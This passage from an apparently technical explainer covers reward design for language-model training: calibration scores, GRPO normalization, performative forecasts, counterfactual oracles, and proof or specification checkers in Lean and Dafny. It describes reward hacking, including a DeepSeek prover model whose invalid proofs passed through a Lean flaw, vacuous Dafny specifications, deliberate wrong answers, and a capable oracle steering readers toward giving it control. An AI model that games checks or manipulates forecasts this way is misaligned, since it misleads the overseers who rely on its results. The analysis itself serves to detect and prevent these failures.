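The log score fails near zero confidence, so a developer can try to keep the model's stated confidence away from zero. Tan and colleagues have the model state a whole number from 0 to 100, which their program converts to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. Log-1 still failed with this limit alone. At the lowest confidence, a right answer still earns 1 − log 202 = −4.3, and a wrong one loses almost nothing.

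The limit works if the log score also has a small enough weight. With a weight of 1/log 202, about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so trying is never worse than failing on purpose. With this weight, the small Qwen model scored 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9% on the easy, medium and hard questions, almost the same as with correctness-only training. The smaller weight also weakens the incentive to be calibrated, and the calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for RLCR. To make Log-1 safe at full weight, the lowest permitted confidence would have to be 27%, and the model could no longer report that an answer was very unlikely to be right.

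In some applications, such as medical advice, developers may prefer that the model decline to answer when it is unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones, so that abstaining is better when the model's chance of being right, p, is below t. When the change is applied to RLCR, however, the actual threshold is 2t, because an honest answer has an expected reward of (p − t)² and a deliberate error with confidence 0 gets t². If a developer sets t to 25%, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward on every question where p is below 50%. The modified reward is Brier-2 with a different scale and a constant added.

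Kalai's quiz avoids the confusion by treating an abstention as a separate response with a reward of 0. This also allows a program to distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a wrong answer.

### An algorithm that rescales the reward

A reward can meet all three conditions and still train the wrong behavior if the algorithm changes it first. The standard version of GRPO, the method used in the likelihood hacking experiments, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, which is harmless here, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can train the wrong behavior.

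Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind and can't tell which ones it gets wrong. It answers one such question twice, giving the same answer with 80% confidence and then with 90%. Under RLCR, the reward for 90% is 0.03 higher if the answer is right and 0.17 lower if it is wrong. On average it is 0.01 lower (0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.17 = −0.01), so training should favor 80%.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, because two rewards always lie the same number of standard deviations from their average, however far apart they are. The 90% report now gains one unit in 80% of cases and loses one unit in the other 20%, so training favors it. The same calculation favors 95% over 90%, and so on up to certainty. For answers that are right less than half the time, training pushes the confidence down to zero. The same problem occurs in larger groups when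 the reported confidences are close together.

A proper score discourages overconfidence by penalizing rare mistakes heavily, but the division gives those mistakes no more weight than common successes. Bereket and Leskovec describe the resulting overconfidence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Tan and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for omitting the division from all their training runs.

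### Calibration error as a reward

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so no confidence strictly between 0 and 1 can match its accuracy exactly. This complicates using calibration error as the reward, which developers might do because they already judge these models by it.

If a program applies the measure to one answer at a time, the error is |c − a|, and its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. This is linear in c, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected error of 0.48 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

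In larger batches, a model can raise its reward by giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose it gives 50 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right and 50 that each have a 50% chance. If it reports these chances honestly, the accuracy in each group will still differ a little from the stated confidence because of random variation, and the expected calibration error is about 0.045. If it reports 70% for all 100 answers, the random deviations in the two groups partly cancel, and the error falls to about 0.033, but the user can no longer tell which answers to trust more. The model would earn an even higher reward by answering everything wrongly with confidence 0, because the error would then be exactly zero.

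Haghtalab and colleagues studied this problem for sequences of forecasts in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). They called a measure truthful if honest forecasts come close to the lowest expected penalty, and found that the existing measures they examined were far from truthful.

Scoring each answer separately with a proper rule and then averaging removes the advantage of pooling. In the example with 100 answers, the average Brier penalty is 0.17 for the honest reports and 0.21 for reporting 70% for every answer.

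## Forecasts that change the outcome they forecast

A language model that chooses its own answer controls the event it forecasts, but even a forecaster who only publishes a number can influence the event. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that if a lender refuses a loan because software predicts the applicant will go bankrupt, the refusal can make bankruptcy more likely.

The assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event excludes forecasts that change their own outcomes. Boeken and colleagues trace this assumption to John McCarthy's 1956 paper. In a letter about the paper, McCarthy (1981) wrote that he had in mind someone paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The assumption is safe for weather forecasts, but not for forecasts of bank runs, elections or traffic jams.

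Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe this influence with a function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event if the forecaster reports p. A fixed point is a forecast with f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. An optimal report has the best expected score, taking the reaction into account. If the forecast has no influence, f is constant, and under a strictly proper scoring rule the optimal report is the fixed point.

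### A forecaster who gains by being wrong

Suppose fuel stations have a 40% chance of running dry this weekend, and an official forecaster publishes a probability p. Drivers who expect a shortage fill up early, so publication moves the true probability 30% of the way from 0.4 to p:

f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p

The only fixed point is 0.4. Under Brier's quadratic penalty, the forecaster's expected loss is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to

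0.28 − 0.26p + 0.4p²

This is lowest at p = 0.325, where the true probability is 0.3775.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Squared error (p − f)² | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.0196 | 0.2244 | 0.2440 |
| 0.325 | 0.3775 | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.0049 | 0.2451 | 0.2500 |

The loss is the sum of the two middle columns. Near the fixed point, a small misstatement adds very little to the loss through the squared error, while the event's unpredictability changes in proportion to the misstatement. The forecaster can therefore lower her loss by pushing the event's probability away from 50%. Here that means understating the risk, which happens to make a shortage less likely. If the chance had started at 60%, she would report 67.5% and make a shortage more likely.

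### Why honest reports are almost never optimal

Other scoring rules have the same problem. As the section on probability forecasts explained, each proper rule comes from a convex function G. For two outcomes, the expected score of a report p is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p), and its slope is

G″(p)·(f(p) − p) + G′(p)·f′(p)

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence there (f′ = 0) or G is at its lowest point, which for the usual rules is at a forecast of 50%. At any other fixed point, the forecaster can raise her score by making a less accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. If f is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, then with probability one no fixed point is optimal, apart from forecasts that assign some outcome zero probability.

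Setting the slope to zero also gives the size of the error:

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p)

Under the quadratic rule, the gap between the best report and the true probability equals the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the fuel example, the best report is 32.5% and the true probability is 37.75%, a gap of 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525. The log score's gap is slightly smaller, at 4.6 percentage points, with a best report of 33.4% and a true probability of 38.0%.

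The formula applies only when the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the influence is twice as strong, so that f(p) = 0.16 + 0.6p, the fixed point is still 0.4, but a report of 0% now gets the highest expected score under the quadratic rule. The true probability of a shortage is then 16%, so anyone who relied on the forecast would be unprepared for one.

To see how large the errors can be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear response functions for five outcomes and found the optimal report for 948 of them. Under the quadratic rule, the distance between the report and the true distribution averaged 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome and understating another by 7 percentage points each. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Because the functions were arbitrary, these figures show that large errors are common in the model, but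 not how often they occur in practice.

### Two outcomes and three

Choosing G so that G′ is always small compared with G″ keeps the error small. If G′ is the exponential function e^(Kp), then G″ is K times G′, and the error is f′/K. With K = 30, the fuel forecaster's best report is 41.4%, and the true probability is then 40.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes and any known limit on the forecast's influence, one can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error as small as one likes.

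Such rules are impractical because the stakes vary too much. The penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to G″, which for K = 30 is 3.3 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. A human forecaster would have almost no reason to be careful about low probabilities, and a model trained with such a rule might predict them badly. Another theorem shows that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the stakes grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

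With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For three outcomes, the forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it with contour lines of constant height. The tangent that sets the score is a plane, which is level along the contour at the forecaster's report. She therefore loses almost nothing if the true probabilities lie in that direction from her report, and she gains if moving her report that way also moves the true probabilities uphill. With only two outcomes there is no such direction, which is why the exponential rule works.

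The theorem does not establish how large the remaining error must be. When the influence is weak, the construction in the proof forces an error of only about 1.3% of the influence's strength, but the true minimum could be larger.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

A fixed point is honest, but it may not be harmless. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

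f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The bank's customers would much prefer the first.

The quadratic rule creates no such preference, because the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. But the forecaster can do better by announcing a 100% chance of a bank run. The run then happens with probability 94.6%, and her expected loss falls to 0.054. Announcing a 0% chance gives an expected loss of 0.081.

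Restricting the forecaster to fixed points would prevent the false certainty but not remove the incentive to steer the outcome. Because G is convex, a fixed point between others never has the best score, so under proper rules an extreme one scores best. Under the exponential rule above, this is always the highest fixed point, here the 90% chance of a run. A designer could reverse this by scoring the probability that no run occurs, but she would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

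Sometimes no fixed point exists. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%. If an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the officials' response jumps at 50%. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

### Forecasts for each possible response

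In the outbreak example, the forecaster can instead predict a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the officials do. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures for several air pollution scenarios.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome, because the probability of the outcome given the response then doesn't depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the response separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

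A correct forecast now exists, but classical scoring rules still don't reward it reliably. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, someone always takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. Suppose the actions are medical treatments, and A cures half of all patients while B cures a quarter.

| Forecasts for A and B | Treatment chosen | Patients cured | Expected quadratic penalty |
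|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20%, 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The false forecast for A does not lower the forecaster's score because nobody tests it, and the result for B is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues also prove that classical scoring rules fail in general even if every response has some chance of occurring. An honest forecast may make a hard-to-predict response more likely, and a forecaster can then score better by lying, even about responses that people do test.

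### Decision markets and a share of the result

A decision market asks traders to forecast the consequences of each available action, then uses their forecasts to choose one. To keep the traders honest, the decision maker has to choose every action with nonzero probability and divide the score by that probability, which is the same correction as importance weighting. Suppose the doctors give the treatment with the better forecast to 90% of patients and the other to 10%. If the forecasts favor A, its penalty is multiplied by 1/0.9 in 90% of cases, and B's is multiplied by ten in 10% of cases. The expected total is the sum of the two ordinary penalties, whichever treatment the forecasts favor. It is 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.53 for the false one.

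Keeping forecasts honest this way means that ten percent of patients get the worse treatment, so 2.5% fewer of all patients recover. Reducing the share to 1% would cut that loss to a tenth, but a forecaster's payment would then depend on rare cases, each weighted a hundredfold. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. Traders may doubt this, because once the forecasts are in, the decision maker does best by choosing the best action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for the consequences, so that the score doesn't depend on the decision. The decision maker can then always take the action that looks best, provided the proxy predicts the consequences well.

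Another solution is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. In 1956, McCarthy asked how to make a weatherman do the research his client would want, and his answer amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. A forecaster who earns a fixed sum for every cured patient will recommend treatment A, but she has no reason to report accurate numbers, since any forecasts that lead to A earn the same. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a proper score for her forecast about the chosen action. If the score's range is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, she can't gain by recommending a worse one. In the example, the accuracy bonus must be less than a quarter of the payment for a cure, so the designer has to know roughly how much the treatments differ.

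### Removing the reward for predictability

In the fuel example, the forecaster gained by reducing the event's unpredictability, f(1 − f). Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the other part of the loss, the squared error (p − f)². Nobody knows f, but several outcomes under the same forecast are enough to estimate the squared error without bias. For two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, their estimate reduces to

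(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

Each factor averages f − p, so the product averages (f − p)². In the fuel example, the expected penalty is zero at 0.4 and positive everywhere else.

The method works for forecasts that apply to many similar cases, such as patients who receive the same prognosis. It doesn't work for a single bank run, because nobody can observe it twice. It also requires that a correct forecast exist. If there are several, each has an expected penalty of zero. The forecaster then no longer gains by choosing an extreme one, but she also has no incentive to choose the best one.

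In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers audits, which impose an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. Adding an audit to a strictly proper score never quite restores honesty, because the penalty for a very small misstatement is close to zero. If the audit penalty in the fuel example is the squared distance from 0.4, the best report rises from 32.5% to 37.9%, and with ten times that penalty it rises to 39.7%. Paying the forecaster a fixed salary and using only the audit does restore honesty, because the forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event.

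However, the auditor has to know the true probability, as Chan acknowledges, and anyone who knows it has little need for a forecast. The audit also compares the forecast with the probability before publication, which may not be a fixed point. In Chan's second model, a confident election forecast leads some of the favorite's supporters to stay home. If the favorite starts with an 80% chance, the audit rewards a forecast of 80%, but publishing that forecast reduces the chance to 69%. The fixed point is 73%, the forecast that would remain accurate after publication.

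### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, were worried about something worse than a shaded probability. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. A very capable one might choose answers that manipulate its readers, for example into giving it more control. Their counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive:

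1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the forecast.

The reward depends only on cases in which the forecast had no readers to influence, so McCarthy's assumption holds whenever the score affects the reward. The best report is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the report.

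What happens when nobody reads a forecast may differ from what happens when people do. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the correct unread forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would be correct only at the fixed point, 10.5.

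The difference can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acts on them. In the outbreak example, no published probability could be right, but this kind of oracle would correctly report that a large outbreak would follow if nobody read its forecast.

The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring. Its reward must also cover only the current question, since otherwise it could gain by influencing later ones. The automatic system must settle the question without human help. An answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. Users must also not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle's best forecast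 would describe a world in which people read the second one's answer, and the two oracles could influence events together.

Erasures also have drawbacks, because users lose the erased forecasts and the oracle learns only from those. If 1% of forecasts are erased, it takes 100 questions on average to produce one training example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by making erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. The quality of the forecasts then depends on how well that model predicts what happens when nobody reads them.

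### Training that ignores its own influence

Whether a system exploits its influence also depends on how it learns. Ordinary supervised learning compares a forecast with the outcome and adjusts it as if the forecast had no effect on the outcome. On average, the adjustment is proportional to G″(p)·(f(p) − p), the first term in the slope formula above. It omits the second term, which represents the influence, so training can settle only where f(p) = p. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring forecasts more likely, and those scores include the effects of the influence. With the same quadratic rule and drivers, supervised learning would move the fuel forecast towards 40%, and reinforcement learning would move it towards 32.5%.

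Retraining a model from scratch on the outcomes of its earlier forecasts has a similar effect. Starting from 32.5%, the fuel forecast would move to 37.8%, then 39.3%, then 39.8%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the deployed model is out of date throughout this process, because each new version changes the data again. Retraining may also never settle on one forecast. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast predicts a jam, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast starting at 20% would alternate between 80% and 20%. Smaller adjustments would bring the forecast to the fixed point at 50%.

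Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets can also come close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight, because a trader who barely moves the price has little influence on the event.

These methods aren't designed to reach a particular fixed point, so the one they reach depends on where they start. In the bank-run example, repeated retraining ends at 90% if it starts just above 60%, and at 10% if it starts just below. Testing may not reveal a problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose predictions affect both the people in the training data and the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the data behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so a model can look accurate on an app's existing users and fail on new ones.

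Developers can also reintroduce influence over outcomes without noticing. Suppose a company trains many forecasting systems by supervised learning, deploys each one publicly for a month, and keeps the one with the best total score. No training step rewards influence, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this kind of selection favors systems that steer events towards predictable outcomes.

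## Proof checkers, type checkers and program verifiers as rewards

A proof cannot change whether its theorem is true, unlike a forecast, which can change the event it describes. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language. These properties make theorem proving attractive for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes language models that write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In training, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, and each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

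This reward involves no probabilities, but it has preconditions of its own, and some of the proofs published in the paper violated them.

### A theorem as a type

Programming languages use types to distinguish different kinds of data. If the function "length" has the type text → number, a type checker rejects any attempt to take the length of a number. The checker only compares the type each function expects with the type the function receives, so it doesn't need to run the program.

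Lean applies the same check to proofs. A theorem is a type, and a proof of the theorem is a term (an expression) of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose f proves "P implies Q" and g proves "Q implies R". Then the function that takes a proof x of P to g(f(x)) has the type "P implies R", so it proves that P implies R. f(g(x)) would be a type error, because g takes a proof of Q and x is a proof of P.

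*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a one-line example in Lean. The proof applies the symmetry rule to h, the assumption that a = b, to get a term of type b = a. Lean would reject h itself as the proof, because its type is a = b.

People rarely write long proofs as terms. They use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "search the library", and Lean's front end turns these into a term. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that the term's type is the theorem. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel will reject it, so users only have to trust the kernel.

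### What "accepted" has to mean

Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. The reward is valid only if four conditions hold. The table shows how a submission can break each one while a weak check still passes.

| Condition | How a submission can break it | Weak check that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is the one set | It keeps the theorem's name but adds the assumption that n is even | A theorem with the right name compiles |
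| There are no new axioms or unfinished steps | It declares the theorem as an axiom, then cites it | A search for Lean's placeholder for missing steps finds nothing |
| Definitions are unchanged | It redefines "even" to include every number | The statement matches the original word for word |
| The kernel accepted the proof | A flaw in the front end drops the theorem before the kernel sees it | Lean finishes without an error |

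The kernel works correctly in all of these cases. Lean accepts axioms without proof by design, and the theorem is true if every number counts as even.

Lean uses the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof step. It works as an axiom that proves anything, and it normally triggers a warning rather than an error, so a reward program that checks only for errors will miss it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that benchmark files usually end each problem with this placeholder. Lean then treats the unsolved problem as proved, so later code can cite it.

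Lean can also settle some claims by compiling a program and running it. This requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

### The proofs that never reached the kernel

The first version of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reported that its 671-billion-parameter model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. Unexpectedly, a model with only 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. The paper called this "skill discovery" and linked it to the small model's unusual technique of rewriting statements about ordinary numbers as statements about cardinals, the sizes of sets.

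Within a day, Lean users had found that both of the small model's published examples were incomplete. They discussed the examples in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started. One problem asks for a proof that a·b ≤ n for a certain kind of matrix. The model's proof rewrites both sides as cardinals, leaves the inequality to the `apply?` tactic, and converts the result back.

This tactic searches Lean's library for useful results. If none of them finishes the proof, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder "sorry" so that a person can keep working. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that leaving the tactic in a final proof is therefore equivalent to leaving a "sorry".

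Lean should have warned about the missing step, but DeepSeek used version 4.9.0, in which the search tactic suppressed the warning if the proof also contained a certain mismatch between levels of types. The detour through cardinals created that mismatch. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that Lean then left the theorem out of its records and never sent it to the kernel, yet still finished without reporting an error.

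Rute lists three such proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a benchmark based mostly on school competitions. The table shows the results of running different checks on them.

| Check | Result for the faulty proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | Pass |
| Look for warnings about missing steps | Pass |
| Send all recorded theorems through the kernel again | Pass, because Lean recorded no theorem |
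| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses | Fail, because the theorem doesn't exist |
| Compare the results with the list of theorems set | Fail, because one is missing |

Participants in Jiang's thread also found a different bug, in Lean 4.19. For some proofs with a placeholder, the command that lists a theorem's axioms reported none. Compiling those files produced an error, so a program that compiles the file and lists the axioms would catch both bugs, while either check alone would miss one.

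### How many proofs were invalid

The flaw hardly affected the large model's results. Users checked the axioms of its published miniF2F solutions, and 438 passed and one failed. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the proofs for all 49 problems with a stricter tool, and they all passed. Two of the 49 formal statements turned out to be much easier than the original problems, and correcting them reduced the total to 47.

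According to later posts in Jiang's thread, a revised version of the paper acknowledges that the small model used the flaw to pass several of its extra PutnamBench problems.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the problem on the same small model. They gave it 32 or 128 attempts at each PutnamBench problem. The attempts were either independent or guided by a tree search, which gave more attempts to plans that looked promising based on whether earlier proofs had compiled and on a language model's ratings. They then listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled and passed the usual search for placeholders. The table shows how many proofs they had to remove.

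| Method | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 4 | 8 |
| Tree search | 11 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search, although a search that follows whatever compiles could well favor invalid proofs. The search may have produced more compiling proofs of every kind, since with a different model it also solved more problems than independent attempts did.

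It is also hard to show that training taught the model this trick. Huajian Xin, who worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said in Jiang's thread that the previous prover's checker also relied on warning messages, but that its proofs had not used the search tactic. This suggests that the trick emerged during the newer model's training, but no published training record shows when it appeared. *LeanTree* speculates that the small model learned the exploit and the large one did not. However, the faulty miniF2F proof probably came from the large model, because the revised paper lists one fewer solution for that model in the same category.

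### Correct proofs of faulty statements

A kernel can only check the formal statement, which people or language models have to translate from ordinary mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems, counting duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

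Some faults make a problem impossible to prove. One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but the formal version is missing a pair of parentheses, so it adds 1 once at the end instead of to each term. For n = 3, the statement becomes 0 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 9, which is false. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, two provers that had solved none of them solved three and two, respectively.

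Other faults make a problem trivial. A problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, describes a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N. The formal version included the assumption that no number smaller than N is a period, without excluding zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period and the assumptions contradict each other. The theorem is then vacuously true, meaning that its assumptions can never hold, and a prover can derive any conclusion from them.

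Provers do find such faults. In another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a user reported that DeepSeek's model had solved a badly translated miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, resolved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

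In these cases the prover proved exactly the statement it was given, so it violated no precondition, and the fault was in the reward. But if the policy writes the statement, it can raise its score by writing a faulty one.

### When the policy writes the specification

In languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer writes a specification along with the code. A "requires" clause states what the program may assume about its inputs, and an "ensures" clause states what it guarantees about its result. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains that Dafny turns the code and specification into a logical formula and passes its negation to an automatic solver. If the negation cannot be satisfied, no counterexample exists and the program is verified.

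Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, and the policy submits this:

```
requires a < b && b < a
ensures m >= a && m >= b
{ m := 0; }
```

The program always returns 0. Dafny still verifies it, because a counterexample would need values of a and b that satisfy the assumption and break the guarantee, and no numbers satisfy both a < b and b < a. A larger verified program could never call this one, because Dafny would first have to prove the impossible assumption. But a reward program that checks each piece of code separately would still reward this code.

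Without the first line, Dafny rejects the program, since 0 is not the larger of 1 and 2. The guarantee is still too weak because it requires the result to be at least as large as both numbers but doesn't require it to equal one of them. A program that returns |a| + |b| meets the guarantee but gives 8 as the larger of 3 and 5.

Weak specifications like this occur in published benchmarks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) shows a specification for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers, that constrains only the length of the result. A list of zeros with the right length would satisfy it. The Verus version also contains a placeholder that makes the verifier assume a falsehood partway through the code, so the verifier can prove anything after that point.

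Experts also make mistakes in specifications. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the IronSpec tool found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

### Measuring empty guarantees

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) tests code that a language model has written and Dafny has verified. The code passes if at least one "ensures" clause refers to something defined in a separate specification of correct results. In an internal audit of the system the paper describes, about 27% of verified components failed. A typical failing component guarantees only that its result is not negative, which a program that always returns 0 can satisfy.

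The test takes less than ten milliseconds per component, but it checks only which names appear. A clause that states the full requirement in different words can fail. A clause such as "the result is correct, or 1 = 1" would pass although it guarantees nothing. The paper acknowledges that the test also misses separate specifications that are wrong or too easy to satisfy.

*Re:Form* (2025), which trained models on Dafny with reinforcement learning, found little sign that the models deliberately wrote empty specifications. It examined 115 failures by comparing each generated specification with a reference. In 60 cases the specification was weaker than the reference, in 51 Dafny could not verify the program, and only four specifications were trivial, three of which guaranteed just "true". However, a weak guarantee is usually easier to prove than a full one, so a reward for verification alone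 would favor weak specifications even if the policy never wrote a trivial one.

Researchers can test a specification in several ways before trusting it. The table shows four of them applied to the task of returning the larger of two numbers.

| Test | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the solver for any input that meets the assumptions | No input satisfies a < b and b < a | Assumptions that allow only a few easy inputs |
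| Try known inputs and outputs | The specification rejects the inputs 3 and 5 | Faults that the examples don't cover |
| Change a correct program slightly and verify it again | Adding 1 to the result still passes, so the guarantee is weak | Faults that the changes don't expose |
| Look for two verified programs that disagree | For 3 and 5, one returns 5 and the other 8 | Faults that no available program exploits |

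*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) inserts concrete test cases into specifications written by language models and requires Verus to prove the resulting claims. To show that a specification is weak, *DafnyCert* supplies an input on which two implementations disagree. Anyone can rerun the comparison without trusting the tool that found the input. Disagreement does not always mean the specification is weak, because some tasks allow several right answers, such as any shortest route between two towns.

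A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes correct specifications that Dafny could not verify until someone rewrote them in an equivalent form. An earlier checker from that benchmark can prove that a specification is strong, but when it finds no proof, the specification may be weak or just hard for the solver.

### Limiting what the prover can change

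The safest way to keep the theorem statement fixed is to store it, along with all definitions, in a file the policy can't edit. The reward program then compiles that file and the submission separately and compares the resulting theorems. Comparing the text is not enough because a model could redefine the symbols in it, as a participant in Jiang's thread warned.

An axiom audit allows only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses, so it rejects the placeholder. SafeVerify, which Tsoukalas used on the 49 solutions, combines this audit with a comparison of theorems and a second pass through the kernel. A separately written kernel would add protection against bugs in Lean's own. These checks also reject some valid proofs. One user found that SafeVerify rejected a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because the proof relied on running compiled code.

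Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state each unsolved problem with a Lean keyword that does not add it to the list of established facts, so that no proof can use it.

A program can also restrict what the policy can write during generation. Pantograph, which connects language models to Lean, can limit the model to supplying individual proof steps, and it immediately rejects any step that introduces a placeholder. Because the model doesn't write a whole file, it can't declare axioms or change the statement it is proving.

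Type-constrained generation applies the same idea to every token by blocking any that could not lead to a well-typed program. After "length(", for example, it allows only expressions that produce text. The strength of this guarantee depends on how much the types express. In the safe probabilistic language of Karwowski and colleagues, the types keep the total mass at one. Types in most programming languages express much less. For example, a function that always returns 0 has the right type for a function meant to return the larger of two numbers.

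In Lean, the type states the whole theorem, so any complete, well-typed term without extra axioms is a proof. To block every dead end, a generator would have to determine whether each partial proof can still be completed. That is as hard as finding the proof, and no algorithm can decide it for all theorems. In practice, a generator can guarantee that each finished step is well-typed, but not that the proof can be completed.

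### Is the verifier perfect?

Researchers often describe formal theorem proving as having a perfect verifier, and the evidence above supports this view for the kernel. The kernel accepted none of DeepSeek's invalid proofs, because Lean never sent them to it, and every later check for whether the theorem existed exposed them. If the kernel accepts a proof that uses only the standard axioms, the theorem as stated is proved.

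But a reward program includes much more than the kernel. It extracts the proof from the model's output, runs Lean, reads the messages and classifies the result as a success or failure. DeepSeek's program apparently used those messages to classify proofs, and the flaw affected that step. The description of a small trusted kernel fits Dafny less well, because its users must trust a large automatic solver instead.

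A participant in Rute's thread advised laboratories to train with their strictest checks, even though this slows training. Auditing the finished proofs can correct a benchmark score, but by then the model has learned from rewards for invalid proofs.

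## How to detect and enforce the preconditions

A checker can judge a submitted proof from the proof alone, but can't tell from a published forecast whether its readers changed the outcome. The table compares what each of the eight cases requires.

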